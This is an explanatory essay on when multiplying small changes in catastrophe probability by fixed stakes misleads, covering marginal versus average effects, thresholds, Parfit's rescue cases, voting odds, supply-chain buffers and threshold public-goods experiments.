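# Small actions and existential risk: when linear expected-value accounting works and when it misleads

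## What linear accounting assumes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one, and so would a permanent world dictatorship, even if billions of people went on living under it. Philosophers still argue over the exact wording. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value.

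People who worry about existential catastrophes often want to know how much one small action, such as a donation or a career, is worth. They usually multiply a tiny change in the probability of catastrophe by everything at stake, or take some large total and give each contributor a proportional share. Both are forms of linear accounting, which values an action as if each unit of it changed risk by a fixed amount and each unit of risk changed value by a fixed amount. This can be an excellent approximation, but it is sometimes off by a factor of a thousand.

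### Probability and expected value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be. Writers on existential risk mostly mean the probability. Craters give some record of how often asteroids have hit Earth, but most of the feared catastrophes have no known frequency, so the probability expresses a degree of belief. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

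The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) discusses the example of buying a chicken at the supermarket. Suppose a farm raises chickens in blocks of a hundred, so that buying one more usually changes nothing. If the purchase has a 1% chance of causing the farm to raise another block, the expected number of extra chickens is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. This is an average over many such purchases, each of which adds either a hundred chickens or none.

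In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill use NASA's Spaceguard Survey as an example involving existential risk. The survey began tracking asteroids near Earth in 1996 and had cost $71 million by 2012. They assume that the impact of an asteroid at least 10 km across would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. On those assumptions, the survey lowered the probability of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. Their most cautious figure for the number of future people is 10¹⁴, which makes the expected gain 0.05 lives per $100. That is twice their figure of 0.025 lives for the same money spent on bednets.

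But that figure is an average over money already spent. Greaves and MacAskill also estimate that spending at most another $1.2 billion would find nearly all the remaining large asteroids. At this stage, $100 buys only 0.00003 lives on the same cautious estimate of future lives. The return is about 1,700 times lower because the survey has already dealt with most of the danger, and bednets now save far more lives per dollar. A donor who used the past average to value the next $100 would therefore rank the two options the wrong way round. On the paper's larger estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴ future lives, finding asteroids is still the better option.

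### The slope and the average

P(x) is the probability of catastrophe when x is the total amount of some action, such as tonnes of a pollutant or hours of dangerous research. The average effect is P(x)/x, the total risk per unit of action. The marginal effect is the change in risk from one more unit, given everything else that happens. For small units, it is the slope P′(x). If the action is protective, the same two quantities describe the risk it averts.

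The average and the slope agree everywhere only if the curve is a straight line through zero. A curve is convex, shaped like a valley, where each further unit adds more than the last, and concave, shaped like a hill, where each further unit adds less. The three curves in this table all reach a risk of 8% after four units:

| Units of action | Linear: 2x | Convex: x²/2 | Concave: 4√x |
|---|---|---|---|
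| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 6% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Average effect at 4 units (points per unit) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slope at 4 units (points per unit) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Someone who knows only that four units produce an 8% risk will estimate two percentage points per unit in every case. That is half the true marginal effect on the convex curve and double it on the concave one. For any curve of the form P = cxᵏ, the slope is exactly k times the average. The proportional-share rule, which assigns 1% of the risk to someone who supplies 1% of a cause, is therefore wrong by a factor of k.

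How much does the bending of the curve matter to one small action? For a smooth curve and a small extra amount d, the Taylor expansion gives

P(x + d) − P(x) ≈ P′(x)d + ½P″(x)d²

The first term is the slope times the size of the step. The second corrects for curvature, with P″ positive where the curve is convex and negative where it is concave. As the step gets smaller, d² shrinks much faster than d, so the correction soon becomes negligible. On the convex curve at four units, the slope is 4 and P″ is 1, so a step of 0.01 adds 0.04 percentage points from the first term and 0.00005 from the second. Ignoring the curvature understates the total by about an eighth of one percent, while using the average of 2 instead of the slope of 4 understates it by about half.

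Linearity is a very good assumption for one small action, provided the slope is right and the curve has no sudden jump nearby. Most of the serious errors come from using the wrong slope, or from applying the right slope to a great many actions at once.

An economic model shows how the second error builds up. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, writes the risk of extinction as

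δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case the starting risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. After spending worth g years of GDP, then, the risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × 2⁻ᵍ.

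At the start, this curve falls by 0.35 percentage points per year of GDP. For a gift of one millionth of a year's GDP, the straight line is accurate to about one part in three million. At the same rate, small gifts adding up to a whole year's GDP would reduce risk by 0.35 points, but the curve gives 0.25. Three years' worth would reduce it by 1.04 points, which is more than the initial risk, while the true reduction is 0.44. The linear estimate is accurate for any one of these gifts if it comes first, but it increasingly overstates the effect of later ones.

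(Jones's risk curve is convex, because it falls steeply and then flattens out. The curve of risk *averted* is the same curve upside down, so it is concave. Diminishing returns to protection always look like this.)

### Halving 20% and halving 1%

A project that lowers a risk from 20% to 10% and one that lowers a risk from 1% to 0.5% both halve the risk, a relative reduction of 50%. The absolute reductions are 10 percentage points and 0.5 percentage points. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the first project saves 800 million lives in expectation and the second saves 40 million. Expected-value calculations use the absolute reduction, which can't be worked out from the relative reduction without the starting risk.

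In their estimate for work on the safety of advanced AI, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at at least 0.1%. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes, which gives an absolute reduction of 0.001 percentage points. The expert estimates they cite put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 10%. At a starting risk of 10%, the same spending with the same relative effect would be worth a hundred times as much.

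Loose wording can hide whether a reduction in risk is absolute or relative. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a forum post from April 2026, assumes in its low case that the whole field has a 1% chance of achieving "a 1% decrease in the final risk". It multiplies 83 billion years of life by 0.01 twice, then divides by 10,000 researchers to get 830 years of life each. That works if the decrease is one percentage point. If it is 1% of a starting risk of 10%, the result is 83 years per researcher.

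One way to avoid the confusion is to use an absolute unit. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, another forum post, uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. It explains that a ten-point reduction could mean going from 20% to 10% or from 70% to 60%.

### Curved probabilities are compatible with expected value

Expected value itself can handle nonlinear risk. Suppose the future is worth V if humanity survives and nothing if it does not, and let P(x) be the probability that humanity does not survive, given a total amount x of some action. The expected value is then (1 − P(x)) × V, which is linear in P even when P is not linear in x. An extra action d changes the expected value by −[P(x + d) − P(x)] × V, and the difference in brackets accounts for any curvature in P.

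People in Jones's model maximise expected utility, so they should keep spending until the benefit of a little more safety equals the loss from a little less consumption. That condition depends on the slope δ′(x), the rate at which the next dollar reduces risk. With the baseline numbers, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP for ten years. At that level, spending averts an average of 0.21 points of risk per year of GDP, but the next dollar averts risk at a rate of only 0.12. A planner who used the average would want to spend too much because they had overestimated the effect of further spending, not because the expected-value rule was wrong.

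Some philosophers reject the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. If all deaths count equally, expected utility always favours the second, which has half as many expected deaths, so it cannot accommodate a special concern to avoid large disasters. This dispute is about attitudes to risk, and it would arise even if every response curve were linear.

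### Three shortcuts

Linear accounting uses up to three shortcuts: taking a proportional share of a total, adding risk reductions together, and multiplying a change in risk by a fixed value of the future. They fail for different reasons, so one can be accurate in a calculation where another is badly wrong.

The microdoom post shows how dividing a total effect equally among people can overstate what one more person would add. If 350 people have together cut existential risk by ten percentage points, the average is 286 microdooms per person. Another model in the post assumes logarithmically diminishing returns, reaching a 20-point cut with 100,000 people, and credits one additional recruit with 49 microdooms. The logarithmic model also gives the first 350 people about ten points (20 × ln 350 / ln 100,000 = 10.2), so nearly all of the sixfold gap comes from the difference between average and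 marginal effect. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* made the same objection to a similar division, arguing that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 people have.

Diminishing returns can also make a proportional share too small. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a philanthropist with $10,000. If $1 billion can lower the chance of an asteroid collision by 1 in 120,000, the proportional share of $10,000 is 1 in 12 billion, and they call this "naive" reasoning approximately correct. They admit that a small gift would achieve less than its share if returns increased with scale. But they think diminishing returns are much more likely, because sensible funders take the best opportunities first and researchers have observed diminishing returns in many fields. If they are right, the first $10,000 of a *future* billion does more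 than its share. This defence is reasonable, but it only covers money not yet spent. Dividing up what a field has *already* achieved gives too large a share, as the microdoom figures show.

A version of this argument applies to buying chicken. Isaacs and colleagues cite an estimate that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens. The effects of the individual purchases must add up to that total, so they can't all be smaller than 0.76, but this doesn't settle how large the effect of any particular purchase is. The philosopher Mark Budolfson argues that equating one person's expected effect with the average effect of everyone's similar acts is unsound. Isaacs and colleagues accept that the two can differ, but reply that an ordinary purchase is usually typical enough for its expected effect to be close to the average.

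Adding risk reductions gives the wrong total when two projects work on the same risk. Suppose each project alone would halve a 20% risk. Each would remove 10 percentage points on its own, but together they would lower the risk to 5%, a reduction of 15 points rather than the 20 that addition gives. The error nearly disappears when the effects are small. Two projects that each remove a hundredth of the 20% risk achieve 0.398 points together, and addition gives 0.4. Addition is exact if the projects prevent separate scenarios, at most one of which could happen.

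The enormous numbers come from the fixed value assigned to the future. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad's series about how such estimates become inflated, begins with a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If an existential catastrophe would cause the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives, lowering its probability by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that avoiding the catastrophe secures the full value of an average future.

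*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post, disputes that assumption. Preventing near-term extinction makes worlds with almost no value less likely, but it need not make the astronomically good worlds, which supply most of the expected value, much more likely. The probability might go mainly to futures only slightly better than extinction. The post bases this claim more on a prior judgement than on measurement, but anyone who multiplies by a fixed V has to reject it.

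The estimate also depends on how long the danger lasts. A commenter on the microdoom post points out that two people can agree on how much some work lowers risk over a given period and still disagree a hundredfold about how many microdooms it averts, if one expects the period of heightened risk to be a hundred times shorter.

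## Thresholds: when one small act may decide the outcome

A threshold is a level of some total at which the outcome changes abruptly. If fishermen take few enough fish from a lake each year, the stock recovers, but at some unknown point one more fish makes it collapse. Someone who adds a little to such a total probably won't affect the outcome, but has a small chance of causing the entire change. Philosophers and political scientists have argued for decades about what such an act is worth. They mostly discuss voting and buying chicken at the supermarket, but much of their reasoning also applies to catastrophes.

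### Parfit's moral mathematics

Much of the debate starts from "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is the proportional-share rule, which Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people without help. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share is twenty lives. The fifth person should therefore stay according to the rule, since twenty is more than ten, but the ten others would then die even though four people were enough to save the miners.

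In another version there are four possible rescuers, and the mission fails if any of them leaves. One of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners is twenty-five, so by the share rule she should go, for a net loss of fifty lives. Parfit proposes comparing what happens if she goes with what happens if she stays. That comparison gives the marginal effect of joining the rescue, which is zero for the fifth rescuer in the original version and a hundred lives for each of the four here.

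Those four marginal effects add up to 400 lives, although there are only a hundred miners. Parfit accepts this because each rescuer saves the hundred with the help of the others. The effects would add up to a hundred if we counted them in order of arrival, crediting the first three rescuers with no lives and the fourth with all hundred. But that wouldn't help a rescuer decide whether to leave, since the mission fails if any of the four leaves.

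Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes a difference given what the other does, but Parfit says both act wrongly because together they kill him. This seems right as a judgement about wrongdoing, but the marginal effect of each shot is still zero. Richard Chappell's blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes the related point that if everyone else in a group is certain to cause some harm whatever one person does, that person makes no difference, and the fault lies with the others.

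The remaining mistakes are ignoring tiny chances, however much is at stake, and ignoring tiny effects on large numbers of people. For the first, Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less, when each reactor component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. With a hundred reactors and a thousand such components in each, there would be a catastrophe every ten days on average. For the second, he imagines a thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice, but if everyone kept their pint for that reason, the men would get nothing.

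### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose a catastrophe happens if some total reaches a threshold, and let G be the gap between the present total and that threshold. G is uncertain because people don't know exactly where the threshold is, how much others will contribute, or both. If G is zero or less, the catastrophe happens anyway. An extra act of size d closes the gap by d, so it changes the outcome only if G is above zero and no greater than d. The act is then pivotal: without it, the total would have stayed below the threshold. The probability of this is

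P(0 < G ≤ d) = F(d) − F(0) ≈ f(0)d

where F(g) is the probability that the gap is at most g, and f is the density of G, meaning the amount of probability per unit around each value. The approximation is good when d is small compared with the uncertainty about the gap. It also takes everyone else's behaviour as given, although real groups facing a threshold may react to what one member does.

f(0) plays the same part here as the slope of a smooth risk curve. The outcome itself jumps, but uncertainty about where the jump lies spreads it out into a smooth (here S-shaped) curve of probability. The number of contributors doesn't appear in the formula at all. It matters only if it affects how likely the gap is to be close to zero.

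Suppose the present total is 10,000 units and an act adds one more. Suppose also that G has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 100 units. The proportional share of one unit is the risk divided by 10,000.

| Mean gap | Risk of catastrophe | Proportional share | Chance that one more unit is pivotal | Pivotal chance ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.003% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 420 |
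| 200 | 2.3% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 240 |
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 80 |
| −200 | 97.7% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 |
| −600 | 99.9999999% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000006 |

At a mean gap of 200, the share rule underestimates the effect of adding a unit by a factor of about 240. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, one unit's share is about 18,000 expected deaths, but adding a unit causes about 4.3 million. At a mean gap of −600, the total has almost certainly passed the threshold already. The rule assigns each unit 800,000 deaths, but one more unit adds about half a death in expectation. As with sending a fifth rescuer to the platform, the rule overstates the effect of adding one more, here by a factor of more than a million.

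The level of risk alone isn't enough to work out the pivotal chance. One more unit matters equally at a risk of 2.3% and at 97.7%, because in both cases the threshold is two standard deviations from the expected total. So someone who is fairly sure the catastrophe is coming can have as much reason to hold back, or to help, as someone who is fairly sure it isn't.

The chance of being pivotal also depends on the amount of uncertainty, and more uncertainty can raise or lower it. If the mean gap stays at 200 but the standard deviation falls from 100 to 50, the pivotal chance drops about 200-fold, to 2.7 in a million. If the standard deviation instead rises to 200, the chance more than doubles, to 1.2 in a thousand. At 1,000, the chance is down to 0.4 in a thousand, because the probability is spread over many more possible gaps. For a normal distribution, the chance peaks when the standard deviation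 equals the distance between the expected total and the threshold. Better information about a threshold can therefore make a small act look much less important or more important, even if nothing in the world has changed.

### When the proportional share is exact

The share rule gives the right answer in one simple case, when the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum M. If the present total is x, the probability that the threshold lies at or below x is x/M. Dividing this probability by x gives a share of 1/M per unit. The chance that the threshold lies within the next unit is also 1/M, so the two agree at every total up to M.

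It is hard to believe that the range of possible thresholds starts at zero, because then the first unit was as likely to set off the catastrophe as the next one. Suppose instead that the first a units are known to be safe, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a and M. The risk at a total of x is then (x − a)/(M − a), but each further unit has a 1/(M − a) chance of being pivotal, which is x/(x − a) times the share. If the total is 10,000, the share rule is too low by a factor of two if the first 5,000 units were safe, and by a factor of a hundred if the first 9,900 were.

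Dividing a threshold risk equally among all the units of a long-running activity can understate the risk from later units, because the early units are counted even though they added nothing to the risk.

### Elections

Elections are a threshold case with plenty of data. With an even number of other voters, one more vote can change the result only if the others tie. If there are n of them and each independently supports a given candidate with probability p, the chance of a tie is approximately

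√(2/(πn)) × [4p(1 − p)]^(n/2)

With a million other voters, this probability is about 1 in 1,250 if p is exactly 50%, and about 1 in 10⁹⁰ if p is exactly 51%. In the blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calls people who believe such tiny figures "the p = 10^-90 crowd".

Nobody knows p that precisely before an election. Suppose a forecaster expects 51% support but treats the true level as normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The chance of a tie is then close to the density at 50% divided by n, which is the f(0)d formula again with d equal to one vote:

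| Expected support | Known exactly | Uncertain by two points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 51% | 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 1 in 57,000 |

A one-point lead lowers the chance of a tie by 87 orders of magnitude when p is known, but by 12% with ordinary forecasting uncertainty.

Jason Brennan used the known-p model to argue that voting to change the outcome is pointless. He imagined an election with 122 million voters, a better candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion, and a 50.5% chance that each voter supports her. The expected benefit of one vote is then about $10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), Zach Barnett points out that changing 50.5% to 50% raises the benefit to over a million dollars. He thinks the model is wrong to treat an ordinary polling lead as almost a guarantee of victory. He cites alternatives, including models by I. J. Good and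 Lawrence Mayer (1975) and by Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild (1981), and reports that many such estimates of the chance that one vote decides the election come out at around one over the number of voters.

A simple argument by the philosopher Toby Ord gives a minimum for the chance of a tie without any detailed model. He assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. The peak is on the favourite's side of 50%, so a tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the underdog wins. With n voters, there are about n/2 of those results, so if the underdog's chance of winning is p_u, the chance of a tie is at least 2p_u/n. For an underdog with a 10% chance of winning among a million voters, the minimum is 1 in 5 million.

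Barnett raises this minimum to 10p_u/n by also assuming that favourites who fail to win a majority come within ten points of the winner at least half the time. This assumption is cautious, since favourites lost twelve US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 and came within ten points in eleven of them.

These arguments don't make every vote important. Gelman notes that the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is far below one divided by the number of voters there, because the underdog has almost no chance of winning the state. A reader of his post objected that the calculation only restates the forecaster's prior beliefs, and that a forecast concentrated tightly enough around a result other than a tie makes the chance of a tie as small as one likes. That is true, but past forecasts and results give some evidence about how concentrated a forecast should be.

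Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, applied this using state-by-state forecasts from a week before the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if it were. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance. Gelman (2016) estimated the chance for the 2016 election at 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, and practically zero in Wyoming or Oklahoma.

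Almost no large election has ended in a tie, so researchers estimate how often ties occur from near misses. Barnett describes a method that counts an election with a margin under 100 votes as a hundredth of an election decided by one vote. He cites *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) as an example. There is no comparable record for existential catastrophes, so f(0) has to come from judgement about the threshold.

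Even a small chance of deciding an election can justify voting, because the total benefit of electing the better candidate grows with the population while the chance of a tie shrinks. Barnett calculates that if the chance is at least one over the number of citizens, voting is worthwhile when the better candidate would benefit the average citizen by more than twice the cost of voting. If one candidate would spend the US government's $10,000 of annual revenue per citizen 5% more efficiently, the benefit is $500 per citizen. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (Liron and Enoch, 2023) replies that this reasoning may apply to far fewer real elections than Barnett suggests.

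Ord's argument also works for catastrophes. Suppose the distribution of possible thresholds has a single peak, and the present total is still below it. The next unit is then at least as likely to cross the threshold as any earlier unit was. The earlier units together account for all of the present risk, so the next one must add at least a proportional share, which is the present risk divided by the number of units so far. That share can overestimate the added risk only after the total has passed the peak.

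### Chickens, T-shirts and buffers

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that expected value answers the worry that a single purchase makes no difference. He rejects assigning each buyer a proportional share of the harm, because belonging to a group that causes harm doesn't mean that one's own act causes any. But he thinks a small chance of causing a large harm is enough to make the act wrong.

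In Kagan's main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. One customer's purchase changes his order only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, regardless of when that customer buys. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two without any one of them, including the 50th. If exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by staying away. Kagan puts the chance of an exact multiple at 1 in 25, since a shopper without special information has no reason to think one remainder more likely than another. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore 1/25 of a 25-chicken crate, or one chicken, as with the farm that raises them in blocks of a hundred.

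Kagan admits that his conclusion depends on what the shopper knows. If a shopper somehow learned that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, a 67th purchase would not change the number of chickens, and his argument against buying one would no longer apply.

Budolfson thinks people usually do have this kind of information. He describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that buying one T-shirt leads to about one more T-shirt on average. But if monthly sales are normally distributed with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of buying one T-shirt is that chance times the extra 5,000 shirts, or about 0.00000006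 shirts.

Richard's surplus stock is a buffer, which absorbs small changes in demand. Budolfson says real supply chains are full of buffers. For example, shops sell old meat for dog food, and ranchers respond to bad prices by feeding their cattle less. Similarly, he says that turning off one household's lights slightly changes the local voltage but almost certainly doesn't change how much power the plants produce. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Julia Nefsky uses his argument in her survey of the debate to question whether expected value can help when the chance of making a difference is tiny.

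Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. A supply chain that ignores most changes in demand will have to make a larger adjustment when it finally responds. Budolfson denies that the adjustment must be large enough to compensate. He says ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds even if one purchase somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent. Hedden answers that this argument applies only to the short run, since lower profits this year can lead some ranchers to leave the business or have less money to spend on cattle next year. That makes some long-run effect likely, but it doesn't prove that the effect is as large as the average. Hedden also points out that it may not need to be that large. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, even 0.01 extra chickens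 per purchase is too many.

Kagan's other premise, that the shopper has no idea how close the next threshold is, is stronger than his argument needs. The shopper's uncertainty only has to be fairly wide compared with the distance between thresholds. Suppose that thresholds are T purchases apart, that crossing one adds T chickens, and that total purchases are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is half of T, the expected effect of one purchase is within 1.5% of one chicken, wherever the expected total falls. If the standard deviation is only a tenth of T, the expected effect is about four chickens when the expected total is right at a threshold, and about 0.00003 when it is halfway between two.

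Richard's T-shirts fail this test, because a standard deviation of 500 is a tenth of the 5,000-shirt jump and the usual sales are far from the trigger. Hedden argues that the chicken market passes it, because people can know that buffers exist without knowing where the resulting thresholds are. He doubts that even industry experts could locate them. On the evidence that Hedden and Budolfson offer, Hedden has the better case for shoppers, though Budolfson is right that no purely logical argument could settle the question. Hedden treats voting differently, since voters can often tell from polls that a threshold is far away.

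Hedden mentions an important exception in a footnote. Someone might know neither the total nor the threshold and still know that they are far apart, as they could if Richard deliberately set up his business so that demand never came near its limit. Hedden sees little reason to think that a world market of independent producers works like this. A reactor or a dam more plausibly does, because its engineers add a safety margin to whatever load they expect.

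A market also has one threshold after another, so moving away from one brings a shopper closer to the next. Extinction can happen only once, so if the total is far below or far above the threshold, no other threshold is nearby to bring the expected effect back towards the average. Even if Kagan's argument about chickens succeeds, it does not justify dividing an existential risk equally among everyone who contributes to it.

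### Harms without a sharp trigger

Nefsky has a different objection, that some harms don't seem to have a trigger. It applies even if people know nothing about the total. In Parfit's example, a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the current on a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony. But if no single press makes anyone's pain worse, the calculation can't include a small chance that one press causes a large harm.

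Kagan argues that a series of small steps can't cause pain unless at least one of them makes a difference to how the victim feels. Suppose an electric current is turned up one setting at a time. A victim who is asked "are you in pain?" says no when the current is off and yes when it is at full strength. If the answer never changed between one setting and the next, it would still be no at the end, so at least one step must make a difference to how the victim feels. According to Hedden, Nefsky replies that the answers might change because of something other than the feeling, such as tissue damage, and that feeling different isn't the same as feeling worse. She also gives examples that don't involve feelings, such as two communities with an equal claim to a supply of water. Dividing the water roughly evenly is fair, and moving a few drops from one community to the other doesn't make the division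 any less fair.

Hedden agrees that the victim's answers prove too little, and argues instead from how comparisons work. If A is exactly as tall as B, and B is exactly as tall as C, then A is exactly as tall as C. He thinks the same holds for "exactly as painful as", "exactly as fair as" and "exactly as good as". If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which it isn't. Some neighbouring settings must therefore differ in how painful they are, even if the victim can't tell which. Hedden cites the philosopher John Broome, who counts two things as equally good only if neither is better and anything better or worse than one is also better or worse than the other. On that definition, if each thing in a series is exactly as good as the one before, the last can't be worse than the first.

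Chappell had answered Nefsky more briefly in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He thinks people misdescribe these cases. In his view, either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones, and the expected harm is much the same either way. The earlier threshold example, with a mean gap of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, supports this. If the harm builds up evenly over 50 units around the threshold instead of arriving all at once, the expected harm from one more unit rises by only 3%. Spreading out the harm makes little difference as long as the spread is narrow compared with the uncertainty about where the threshold is. This matters for existential catastrophe because extinction has a fairly clear threshold, but a drastic loss of humanity's potential may not.

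Hedden admits that his argument about comparisons doesn't cover one kind of case. Two outcomes can be so different in kind that neither is better, yet they aren't exactly equal. Philosophers call this relation parity. He suggests that climate change might be such a case. A little more carbon dioxide makes some people less comfortable and others more so, and leaves some animals with less food and others with more. Perhaps no single increment makes the world worse, although all of them together clearly do.

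Even then, expected value can sometimes give an answer. Let V(j) be the value of the outcome when j people act harmfully, and suppose that one person thinks every number of other participants from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely. By joining in, this person loses on average

(1/n) × {[V(0) − V(1)] + [V(1) − V(2)] + … + [V(n − 1) − V(n)]} = [V(0) − V(n)]/n

The intermediate values cancel out, so joining in has a lower expected value as long as everyone acting harmfully is worse than nobody doing so, however one ranks the outcomes in between. The expected harm from joining in is exactly one person's proportional share of the total harm, whether or not there is a threshold.

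But this assumes that three other participants are as likely as 997. Someone who is sure that at least 900 of 1,000 people will act harmfully, but has no idea how many of the other 100 will, should compare V(900) with V(1,000) and divide the difference by 100. The result can be much larger or smaller than an equal share of the whole harm. Where parity makes the two outcomes hard to compare, this calculation may not determine what the person should do.

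## How groups behave when a shared loss has a threshold

The chance of being pivotal depends on how close everyone else brings the total to the threshold, but the others are also deciding what to do and may be watching each other. Economists study this with the threshold public-goods game, in which every member of a group suffers a loss unless the group's contributions reach a target. The game shows when self-interest is enough to prevent a shared disaster. Paid volunteers have played many versions of it.

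### When contributing pays

In the simplest version, each of n players either contributes, at a cost of c, or keeps the money. If at least t players contribute, nobody loses anything. Otherwise every player loses v, including those who contributed. A contribution is pivotal only if exactly t − 1 others contribute, so a self-interested player should contribute if

(chance of being pivotal) × v ≥ c

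which is the rule that McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, derives for a group that may not know the threshold.

Suppose each of ten players can pay €1 to help prevent a loss of €5 each, and everyone knows that six contributions are needed. If exactly six people contribute, each of them is pivotal, like Parfit's four rescuers, and would lose €5 by trying to save €1. The other four gain nothing by joining in. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If nobody contributes, a single contribution achieves nothing, so that is an equilibrium too. Palfrey and Rosenthal, who introduced this game in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, proved that having the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium, but not that a group will reach it.

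Now suppose the players know only a range of equally likely thresholds. The table gives the number of contributors in equilibrium, leaving aside players who choose at random:

| Possible thresholds | Chance of being pivotal within the range | Contributors if the loss is €5 | Contributors if the loss is €20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6 or 0 | 6 or 0 |
| 5 to 7 | 33% | 7 or 0 | 7 or 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 10% | 0 | 10 |

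A little uncertainty leads to one extra contribution, because people who have reached six contributions would rather pay for a seventh than run a one-in-three risk of the loss. With the widest range and a €5 loss, a contribution costs €1 and saves the contributor only €0.50 on average, so nobody contributes, even though each contribution would save the group €5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if all ten contributed, but each person does better by not contributing.

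If the loss is €20, the same wide range has the opposite effect. Even the first contributor has a 10% chance of being pivotal, which is worth €2, so the equilibrium with no contributions disappears. McBride proves more generally that greater uncertainty about the threshold raises contributions when the loss is large enough compared with the cost of contributing, and lowers them when the loss is small. His experiment supported this only moderately. People contributed more often when they thought they were more likely to be pivotal, but they didn't follow the payoff-maximising rule.

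### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

In a 2008 experiment on what they called the collective-risk social dilemma, Manfred Milinski and his colleagues had students play in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the total fell short of €120, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had left, depending on the version. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

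The failures at 10% were reasonable, because a player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20, while players in a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €36 each. At 50%, both options left an average of €20. Failing was clearly a mistake only at 90%, where paying nothing left an average of €4.

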